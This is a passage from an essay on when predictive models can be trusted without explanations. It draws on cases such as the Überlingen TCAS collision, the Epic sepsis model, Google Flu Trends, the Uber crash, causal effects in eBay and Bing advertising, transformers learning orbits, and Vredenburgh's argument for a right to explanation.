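Chludzinski (1999) describes an evaluation of an earlier version of TCAS that found 639 simulated encounters in which both pilots responded properly and the aircraft still came within 100 feet of each other vertically at their closest point. Engineers sorted these into 30 categories and studied one example of each while preparing version 7. Such tests deliberately look for failures, so the number found doesn't indicate how often failures would happen in ordinary flying.

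On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of these advisories, told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Kochenderfer and colleagues say the collision would not have happened if TCAS had switched the Boeing's advisory to a climb. But version 7.0 did not reverse an advisory while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, according to *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. EUROCONTROL says the same flaw contributed to a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reports that researchers found eight other cases in Europe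 over five years in which only chance prevented a collision.

According to Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009), the reversal logic rested partly on assumptions and engineering judgement that engineers had to reconsider after experience in service. European specialists' observations led to a proposed change in 2004, which Lincoln Laboratory and a US government centre evaluated. Version 7.1 monitors whether pilots are complying and allows reversals within 100 feet. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reports that independent simulations with real traffic data from Europe, Boston and New York supported the new version.

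The rule of three explains why no trial before release could have ruled out this failure. European incident data later suggested that the dangerous situation arose about once in 200,000 flight hours and that about one case in 200 would end in a collision. At 12.5 million flight hours a year, that is about one collision every four years, but the estimate rests on so few incidents that the true rate could be anywhere from one a year to one every 30 years. Ruling out a rate of one every four years would have taken about 140 million flight hours without a collision, or 11 years of European flying.

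Simulation was therefore unavoidable, but it tests only the behaviour that engineers put into it. Research on the new system met the same difficulty. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, note that earlier work optimised the logic for pilots who respond predictably to every alert, and that flying can be less safe when real pilots respond differently. They added pilots who respond late or not at all. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that earlier analyses of both systems assumed severe limits on how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, so the safety guarantees from those analyses may not hold in real encounters.

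An explanation in the cockpit probably would not have saved the Tupolev. Its crew had 43 seconds between the advisory and the collision, and they were choosing between TCAS and the controller. A clear rule that TCAS overrides the controller would have helped them more than an account of how TCAS calculated its advisory. Readable code did not prevent the flaw, but it let engineers find the condition that blocked the reversal and change it afterwards. It is therefore reasonable to rely on such a system without an explanation only if the tests include pilots who disobey it and engineers keep looking for cases in which it nearly failed.

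### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. He argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible mechanism should not count for more than a well-run trial. Requiring models to be interpretable could therefore make them less accurate without making patients safer. He wants regulators to require careful validation and to restrict each model to the task it was validated for.

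His suspicion of plausible mechanisms is well supported. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack patients with irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but a large trial found that patients taking them were more likely to die than those who weren't.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker because a model's inputs depend on what local staff record and when, whereas a tablet contains the same compound in every hospital. Many models also enter use after tests on old records alone, while a drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the treatment.

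The Epic sepsis model is the best-known example of what can go wrong. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold it to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 the company had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

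Wong and colleagues found this by counting, without seeing inside the model, so the case fits London's position quite well. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a model that had not passed the kind of independent test he recommends. But the count did not reveal the cause. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found that the model did much worse when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Some of its apparent skill therefore probably came from signs that doctors already suspected an infection. This discovery also came from a test, but someone had to think of that test, and a published list of the model's inputs would have suggested it much sooner. Better trials would have kept the poor model out of hospitals, though an explanation would also have helped its developers repair it.

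Breast screening now has evidence of the kind London asks for. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the new procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

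Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore counted the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, many of which screening had missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to establish that the software made screening no worse, which was the trial's aim.

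This is a much stronger test than the one the sepsis model had when hospitals began to use it. The women were actual patients, doctors acted on the scores, and later diagnoses revealed failures that nobody could have seen at the time of screening. But the trial covered only one software system in one country's screening programme. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who made the final decisions, so the trial supports using the software with doctors but doesn't establish that it could safely work alone.

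### When a good record expires

A model can pass a fair test and then stop working. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used people's searches to estimate influenza levels in the United States about two weeks sooner than official figures. Its estimates had closely matched past official data. *Importance of Interpretability* attributes its later failure to a change in the distribution of searches. People who search for "fever" may have flu, or may have just seen a news report about it.

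Lazer and colleagues (2014) report in *The Parable of Google Flu* that Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. After a revision, it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspect that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, contributed to this. Google's developers had picked the search terms from 50 million candidates to fit 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by accident. They had removed unrelated terms such as those about high school basketball, which also peaks in winter.

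The developers were therefore right to read the terms, but a person could not have spotted every misleading one, because a search for flu symptoms looks relevant even when a news story prompted it. Comparing the estimates with official figures every week was a more reliable safeguard. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from official figures a few weeks old did better than Google's system, and that combining the two did better still. The advertising models described earlier avoid a similar decline by retraining every day, but that is possible only where true answers keep arriving.

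Even collision avoidance has this problem. TCAS's record comes from less crowded skies. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected satellite navigation to let aircraft fly closer together, and TCAS, with its rules unchanged, would then alert pilots too often to be useful.

### Cars that have to explain a crash

Researchers disagree about whether self-driving cars could ever qualify for the exemption. Rudin and colleagues think a crash nobody can explain would be a problem however reliable the cars were. Someone who accepts London's argument could reply that cars that kill fewer people than human drivers do are worth having anyway, and that banning them until their decisions can be explained would lead to more deaths.

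Both sides need to know how reliable the cars are, and finding out takes a great deal of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by that rate is 275 million. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 56.7 million miles by January 2025. That was enough for the company's researchers to compare injury crashes with those of human drivers, and they reported far fewer, but it was not enough to settle whether the cars also had a lower fatality rate. Developers also keep changing the software, which makes miles driven by an old version weaker evidence about a new one.

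A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 supports part of what Rudin and colleagues say. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her previous movements each time. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Investigators could establish this because the software recorded its classifications in a form that people could read. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, they would have had video of the crash but much less evidence of how the software failed.

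The crash is a reason to keep records that engineers and investigators can interpret. The classifications were readable even though the network that produced them was not, so the crash doesn't show that every part of the car must be inherently interpretable. A better explanation also wouldn't make a dangerous car acceptable. The decision to allow cars on the road can rest mainly on their crash record, if it is long enough and applies to the current software. But even a very safe fleet will sometimes kill people, and its engineers then have to find out whether the other cars have the same fault.

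## When the aim is to learn or to intervene

The tests described so far measure how well a model predicts what will happen. People also want to know why it happens and what would happen if they acted. A forecaster's good record is enough reason to take an umbrella to work when rain is forecast, but it doesn't help someone who wants to end a drought. The pneumonia model predicted deaths correctly but would still have misled a hospital about the effect of sending patients with asthma home.

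Statisticians write forecasts as P(Y | X = x), the probability of an outcome Y among cases in which a feature X happens to have the value x. They write the effect of an intervention as P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if someone sets X to x. The two can differ when something else influences both X and Y. For example, a storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. Knowing that an intervention works is also different from knowing why it works. Doctors knew aspirin's effect long before they knew its mechanism.

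### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Data on rain could help both, but only the first needs to know what causes it. The paper's formula for the value of doing slightly more of something is

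dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀),

where X₀ is the action, Y is the outcome (here, rain) and π is the payoff. The first term is the direct benefit of acting, with the outcome held fixed. The second is the benefit of changing the outcome: how much the payoff depends on the outcome, multiplied by how much the action changes it.

An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so the second term is zero. The first term depends on whether it will rain, so the decision needs only a forecast. If staying dry in the rain is worth ten times the bother of carrying an umbrella, it makes sense to carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. A rain dance has no benefit apart from any rain it brings, so the first term is zero and the decision depends entirely on ∂Y/∂X₀, which an accurate forecast cannot supply. If people dance only when clouds are gathering, rain will often follow a dance, and a model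 could properly use dancing to predict rain.

The paper's real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers trained a regression on 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695. Of all patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% the model rated most at risk, the death rate was 43.5%, according to the paper's table. The text gives 56%, but only the lower figure is consistent with its statement that this group accounts for 10% of all futile operations. The researchers estimated that reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile procedures.

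This calculation doesn't require knowing why a patient is likely to die, but it does rely on causal knowledge from elsewhere. Doctors already knew that the operation helps people who live long enough. Kleinberg and colleagues also left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused, and checked that high-risk patients had not shown signs of needing the operation more, such as extra visits to a doctor for joint pain. The policy would also have a considerable drawback, because 38,533 of the patients whose operations it postponed, nearly four in five, would have survived the year.

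Even when a decision depends only on a prediction, the data can raise a causal question. In bail decisions, a judge needs to predict what a defendant would do if released, but court records contain that information only for the people whom judges did release. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues report in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that an algorithm could reduce both crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They add that achieving such gains requires unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions.

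### Why the truest model may not predict best

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), still the usual starting point for this debate, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that people analyse data either to predict future responses or to extract information about how nature connects inputs with responses. He estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear equation, and drew their conclusions from the fitted numbers. He objected that those conclusions are about the model's mechanism and not nature's, so they may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. He wanted statisticians to judge models by their accuracy on new cases.

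Accuracy is an imperfect guide to the truth as well. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from a standard breakdown of a model's expected squared error:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the part of prediction error that no model could eliminate. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and variance comes from estimating its parameters from a limited sample. A researcher testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and may get it from a model known to be wrong.

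Shmueli gives a condition under which leaving out a real cause improves a linear model's predictions. For a single omitted cause it amounts to

β² × S < σ²,

where β is the true effect of the omitted variable, S is the amount of variation in it that the remaining variables cannot account for, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Suppose, with invented figures, that almond yields in 100 orchards depend on irrigation and fertiliser. Growers who use more of one usually use more of the other, so the correlation between them is 0.9. Both have a standard deviation of 1, the noise variance is 1, and the true effect of fertiliser is 0.2. Then S is 100 × (1 − 0.9²), or 19, and β²S is 0.76. Because this is less than the noise variance, a model that ignores fertiliser will on average predict yields better, even though fertiliser raises them. A grower who assumed that the better predictor included every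 cause might stop buying fertiliser. With 1,000 orchards, β²S rises to 7.6 and the model that includes fertiliser predicts better.

Small samples, noisy data and closely related causes are common in social science and medicine, so this is a practical problem. But Shmueli also thinks researchers in those fields neglect prediction. An accurate black box gives them a benchmark. If the accepted theory predicts much less accurately, it probably leaves out something that researchers could discover.

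### Who buys, and whom an advertisement persuades

Click models predict who will click, and similar models predict who will buy. An advertiser needs a different quantity, the number of sales that would not have happened without the advertisement. For a person with features x, its effect is

effect(x) = P(buy | do(show), x) − P(buy | do(withhold), x).

Suppose a regular customer has a 30% chance of buying whether or not she sees an advertisement, while a newcomer has a 3% chance if he sees it and a 1% chance if he doesn't. A model that predicts purchases will rank the regular customer far ahead, so an advertiser who follows that ranking will waste money on her.

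Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, measured this effect at the online marketplace eBay. In one test, eBay stopped advertising on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that included its own name, but kept those ads on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks returned through the free search results, so eBay had been paying for visits from people who were already trying to reach its site.

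For other search terms, eBay switched off its Google advertisements for about two months in roughly 30% of US media markets and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. A simple regression of sales on advertising spending had implied a return of more than 4,000%, and one that controlled for region and date still implied more than 1,600%. The experiment gave a return of −63%, meaning eBay got back about 37 cents for each dollar it spent. The 95% confidence interval ran from −124% to −3%, so the size of the loss is very uncertain, but a profit is unlikely. The advertisements did win over new and occasional users, but most of the money went on frequent customers who would have bought anyway. eBay was already famous, so a little-known shop might well get a better return.

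eBay would not have discovered the problem from an explanation of the regression. The coefficients were easy to read, and they correctly showed that sales were higher where and when the company spent more on advertising. But shoppers search more when they intend to buy, which raises both advertising costs and sales.

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe a similar trap at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's model predicted clicks on each advertisement without considering the others on the page. The researchers wanted to know whether a strong advertisement in the top position affects clicks on the second one. From three hours of traffic they drew 2,000 pages on which the model gave the top advertisement a click probability below 15%, and 2,000 on which it gave 15% or more. The table shows how often users clicked on the second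 advertisement:

| Top advertisement | All pages | Second advertisement predicted weak | Second advertisement predicted strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% (124 of 2,000) | 5.1% (92 of 1,823) | 18.1% (32 of 176) |
| 15% or more | 7.5% (149 of 2,000) | 4.8% (71 of 1,500) | 15.6% (78 of 500) |

The second advertisement did better below a strong one over all pages, but worse when pages with similar second advertisements were compared. The most likely reason is that some searchers want to buy something and click more on every advertisement. Their searches tend to bring up strong advertisements in both positions, so the model rated the second advertisement strong on 25% of the pages where the first was strong, but on only 9% of those where it was weaker. Searchers' intent is a confounder, a common cause that creates a misleading association. Splitting the pages by the second advertisement's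 predicted strength roughly holds that intent fixed.

The table is more useful as an illustration of the trap than as a measurement of the effect. By the test used earlier for job advertisements, chance could account for every difference in it, including the one over all pages. Bottou and colleagues also warn that other confounders that nobody has thought of might reverse the conclusion again.

They then point out that a more accurate click model could lose money. Suppose a strong top advertisement does draw clicks away from the second. A model that learned this would lower its estimates for second-place advertisements on commercial searches. More of these advertisements would miss the minimum score for the main column and move to the side of the page, where fewer people notice them. The predictions would improve while clicks and revenue fell. To find out whether this would happen, Bing would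 have to test the new model on randomly chosen users, and even that would not capture how advertisers respond, because each auction involves several of them at once.

### Orbits without gravity

In science, the gap between predicting and understanding has a famous precedent. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where planets would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation,

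F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His laws also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would take the same step. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, on ten million simulated sequences of the positions of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

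The researchers then gave the network a little training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Newton's law makes force a simple function of masses and distance, so a network that had already organised its predictions around those quantities should have needed few examples. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that worked directly from the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the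 failure.

An experiment with the board game Othello in the same paper suggests how this can happen. Networks trained on game records usually proposed legal moves. When the researchers retrained one to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had misplaced pieces but still gave the right set of legal moves. The network had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all it was originally trained to do.

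Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, show that the failure with orbits depended partly on design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions a network could use. They then checked which physical quantities a simple linear formula could recover from the network's internal numbers, a technique called linear probing. In the table, 1 means perfect recovery:

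| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network's internal numbers closely matched Newton's forces when it was given two past positions, but they matched Kepler's ellipses when it was given a hundred. The network given a hundred positions also made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to small errors than repeatedly computing a force. Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have favoured the network that captured less of Newton's mechanics. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they present this as speculation.

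Both studies also show limits to what interpretability can contribute. Liu and colleagues found the forces because they already knew to look for them, and nobody searching for an undiscovered law has that advantage. Vafa and colleagues point out that recovering a quantity from a network's internal numbers with a probe does not establish that the network uses it.

### A protein's shape and how it folds

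A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In a blind assessment in 2020, half of its predictions placed the chain's backbone within about one ten-millionth of a millimetre of the structure measured in the laboratory, less than the width of an atom. News reports often said it had solved the protein folding problem.

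AlphaFold solved one part of that problem. Besides the protein's own sequence, it receives the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. This is strong evidence about the final shape, but it doesn't show the order in which the parts of the chain come together.

*Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared the intermediate steps of AlphaFold 2 and several similar programs with laboratory data on how proteins fold. The steps contained some information about folding pathways, but predicted them less well than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) present evidence that AlphaFold has still learned some physics. Even without the evolutionary data, it can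 identify fairly accurately which of several candidate shapes is right, which suggests that it has learned roughly which shapes are stable. That would help to explain why a protein ends up in one shape, but not how it gets there.

AlphaFold is accurate enough for a chemist looking for a drug that fits into a pocket on a protein's surface, because the chemist mostly needs the protein's shape and can check it in the laboratory. A biologist studying diseases in which proteins misfold needs to know how proteins fold, and more accurate predictions of the final shape would not show that.

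### Different explanations for the same data

According to *Goals of Interpretability*, a scientist who wants to learn from a model needs interpretability. This is correct if the scientist wants to learn what the model has learned. But even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, so it may not give the scientist knowledge about almonds or planets.

Breiman saw reason for caution with even the most readable models because, as with underspecification, many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened. Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many may have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman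 prints three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a weight of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. All three equations are transparent, but they would give a reader different ideas of which variables matter.

Breiman found the same effect in neural networks when he trained a small one 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. The thousand genetic models of eye pressure described earlier are a larger example. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that the effect would prevent researchers from determining which model generated their data.

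Breiman argued that researchers who want to learn from a model should first find an accurate one and then extract information from it. His example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone would survive gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced this to 17.4%, and judging by its weights, variables 7 and 11 were the most important. But a regression using only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than the constant guess. A random forest, which is much harder to read, reduced the error rate to 12.3%. Shuffling each variable in turn, the post-hoc method described earlier, identified variables 12 and 17 as important, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%.

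The black box therefore gave better information than the readable model, which counts against the idea that learning requires a model simple enough to read. Other statisticians had repeated a variable selection on 500 random resamples of the same data and distrusted the original result because no variable was chosen consistently. Breiman used the black box to explain this inconsistency. He found that variables 12 and 17 were closely correlated and could stand in for each other, so a selection that included one tended to leave out the other.

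All of this evidence was still about prediction. If variable 12 measured a symptom of liver damage, treating the symptom might not save anyone. Comparing many accurate models can show which findings depend on an arbitrary choice of model, but a finding that appears in all of them is not necessarily causal. The readable pneumonia models all gave similar results for asthma because they were trained on patients who had received the same kind of care.

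### From an explanation to an experiment

Lipton describes a more modest hope that interpreting models will suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. This succeeded in a well-documented search for new antibiotics. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Felix Wong and colleagues measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether they harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million other compounds. For the promising ones, they used a search algorithm to look for the smallest part of the molecule that was enough for the network to predict antibiotic activity.

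The fragments that the algorithm identified were hypotheses about which chemical structures kill bacteria. Researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that those containing one of these fragments were more likely to be active. One group of related compounds worked against strains resistant to standard antibiotics and reduced infections in mice.

The explanation was useful because it turned a list of scores into a family of molecules that chemists could vary and improve. It wasn't essential for finding a drug, since Stokes and colleagues (2020) had already found an antibiotic, halicin, by ranking known compounds with a similar network and testing the best of them, without asking why the network ranked it highly. In both cases, laboratory tests provided the evidence that the compounds kill bacteria. An explanation is a good source of hypotheses when there are too many candidates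 to test all of them and each test is quick and cheap, so that a wrong suggestion wastes little time or money. If checking one hypothesis takes a ten-year trial, researchers need much better reasons for choosing it.

When the aim is to intervene, an explanation can mislead people. *Goals of Interpretability* gives the example of a mobile phone company whose model predicts which customers will cancel their contracts, and argues that the marketing team will find it hard to design a response without knowing why a customer is likely to leave. An explanation might suggest what to offer, by showing that customers with many dropped calls tend to leave, but it doesn't show whether an offer would make them stay. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, analysed two field experiments in which companies had tried to keep customers, and found that those most likely to leave were not necessarily the best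 ones to target. Some had already made up their minds. The companies would have done better to choose customers by how much the offer changed their behaviour. They could estimate this only because they had withheld the offer from some customers at random.

Acting on a prediction can even make it come true. Suppose a model predicts that patients with a certain kind of tumour will die soon whatever doctors do, so doctors stop offering them a demanding treatment that would have helped some of them. More of these patients then die, which makes the model look accurate. In the asthma case, acting on the prediction would have caused deaths that contradicted it, so someone might eventually have noticed, but here the harm confirms the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) therefore argues that developers should focus less on predictive performance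 and more on how a model changes treatment and what then happens to patients. A trial that assigned some of these patients to receive the treatment would reveal the problem. An accurate explanation of why the model expects them to die would not, and it might make doctors more confident in withholding the treatment.

Some experiments are impossible or unethical. Nobody could assign people at random to smoke for thirty years, so researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer by combining many kinds of evidence. Heavier smokers had higher rates of lung cancer, people who quit had lower rates than those who carried on, and tobacco tar caused tumours in animals. Each finding ruled out some of the other explanations for the association. A model that predicted lung cancer from smoking would have shown only the association, however accurate or readable the model was.

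## When people are owed reasons even for a correct decision

Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. One applicant's predicted chance is 14%, and this is exactly right because 14 of every 100 people with her record would fail to repay. The refusal is correct by the lender's standard, and nobody is trying to learn about lending from her case. Many people would still say the lender owes her a reason.

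One reason for this view is that a decision can be correct as a policy for the lender and still be wrong for the applicant. Suppose the lender earns $500 when a borrower repays and loses $4,500 when one defaults. It breaks even when one borrower in ten defaults, so a 10% limit on the risk of default is sensible. But 86 of the 100 applicants like this one would have repaid, so refusing her is probably a mistake, and she can't prove it because she never gets the chance to repay.

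### From self-advocacy to a right

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh sets out a detailed argument for such a duty. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the idea that a right limits what decision-makers may do. The limit is justified if it protects a weighty and widely shared interest from a threat, does so better than the alternatives, and costs no more than everyone affected could reasonably accept. Her argument has five premises:

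1. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to pursue their goals under an institution's rules.
2. The interest is weighty when an institution is hierarchical and people can't reasonably avoid it. Such an institution is fair and legitimate only if people can follow its rules and correct its mistakes.
3. Opacity threatens this interest, whether it comes from an algorithm or a bureaucracy.
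4. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information.
5. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh divides self-advocacy into three abilities, and each gives a refused applicant a different use for reasons. She may want to contest an error, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, to learn how to qualify next time, which researchers call recourse, or to judge whether the rule itself is acceptable. If the refusal was correct, there is no error to contest, though she can't know that until she has seen the reasons. She can still use them to qualify next time or to judge the rule.

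The third use also matters to people who never apply for a loan. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

The fourth premise is open to doubt, because evidence of unfairness may be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who was rejected for every one of several low-skill jobs he applied for in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. He had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Behm never received an explanation, so evidence was enough for him. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not recognise a low test score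 as a sign of discrimination. They would need to know why the employer thought the test relevant. But the case seems to show the value of a lawyer at least as clearly as the value of an explanation. Vredenburgh partly grants this by adding that people should have access to free experts and advocates.

She relies on those experts for the fifth premise too. A simple explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, a detailed one may be too hard to follow, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. She answers that institutions owe a general description of their rules, which experts can help people apply. She cites an Australian government program that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The program would count $1,000 of income in every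 fortnight and treat benefits paid during the months without work as overpayments. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

That method can be described in one sentence, but the general description of a complex model may have to come from a simpler model that only approximates it. Vredenburgh accepts that some descriptions will be somewhat inaccurate. She concludes that the right rules out opaque systems altogether when the stakes are high, the decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, and they have no chance to understand how to meet the rules. She allows more abstract explanations if the decision distributes a benefit instead, and the right doesn't apply if little is at stake.

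### Three answers to one refusal

Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression like the spam filter, with invented weights:

z = −3.8 + 4d + 0.6m − 0.1t,

where d is the share of income that goes on debt payments, m is the number of missed payments in the past two years, and t is the number of years in the current job. The applicant spends 40% of her income on debt, has missed one payment and has been in her job for two years. Her z is −1.8, which gives the 14% chance of default. To get just under the 10% limit, she needs a z of −2.2.

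The lender could tell her only the score and the limit. She would learn how far she was from approval and could ask whether another lender has a higher limit, but she would have nothing to check or change.

A list of the main factors is more useful. One way to rank them is to compare her with the average applicant. Suppose the average applicant spends 30% of income on debt, has 0.2 missed payments and has been in the same job for five years. Compared with that, her missed payment adds 0.48 to her score, her debts add 0.40 and her short time in the job adds 0.30. If the missed payment is someone else's, she can now say so, and correcting the record would cut her predicted risk to 8.3%. If the record is right, she can't change the most important factor and can only wait for it to drop out of the two-year window.

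The lender could also tell her that it would have approved the loan if debt payments had taken 30% of her income. With an income of $3,000 a month, she would have to reduce her payments from $1,200 to $900. This gives her a target, but the lender has chosen it from several, since four more years in the job would have had the same effect. She also can't rely on the target unless the lender is willing to honour it, because a retrained model may have different weights by the time she reapplies.

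| What the lender discloses | Contesting an error | Recourse | Judging the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 14%, limit of 10% | Only if the score conflicts with something else she knows | Shows the distance but no way to cover it | No help |
| Missed payment, debts, time in job | She can check each record | Shows what counts but not how much to change | Shows what counts but not why |
| Approval if debts took 30% of income | She can check the debt figure | Gives a target | Reveals one part of the rule |

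Vredenburgh would not be satisfied with the target, because she wants people to learn what generally helps borrowers repay, and the 30% figure is only a fact about the model. The applicant might reach that figure by spreading the same debt over more years. Advice about what helps people repay discourages this, but producing it requires social science, and it may not show the applicant what this lender will accept.

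The three answers also leave out why the lender counts time in a job. Perhaps she left her previous job to look after a parent. She could accept that every figure is accurate and that people who change jobs default more often, and still argue that a lender should not penalise people for caring for relatives. She needs the lender's reasons for the rule to make that argument well.

### Whether the duty belongs to the decision or the model

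*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that the need for reasons depends on the decision, whether a person or an AI makes it. Robbins would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but would accept a shrug if she suddenly started dancing. He argues that opaque models should not make decisions that need reasons, such as refusing a loan. For other decisions, he thinks only the model's performance matters. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster.

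Attaching the duty to the decision avoids exempting or condemning a whole technology, but Robbins sorts some of his cases too quickly. He says the call software can't cause harm, because a missed cardiac arrest would have gone unnoticed without it, but concedes in a note that operators may stop listening for what it doesn't flag. He also exempts software that checks moles for cancer, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy. But a false negative may send a patient home with cancer, so the software needs careful testing, even if it doesn't necessarily need to give reasons.

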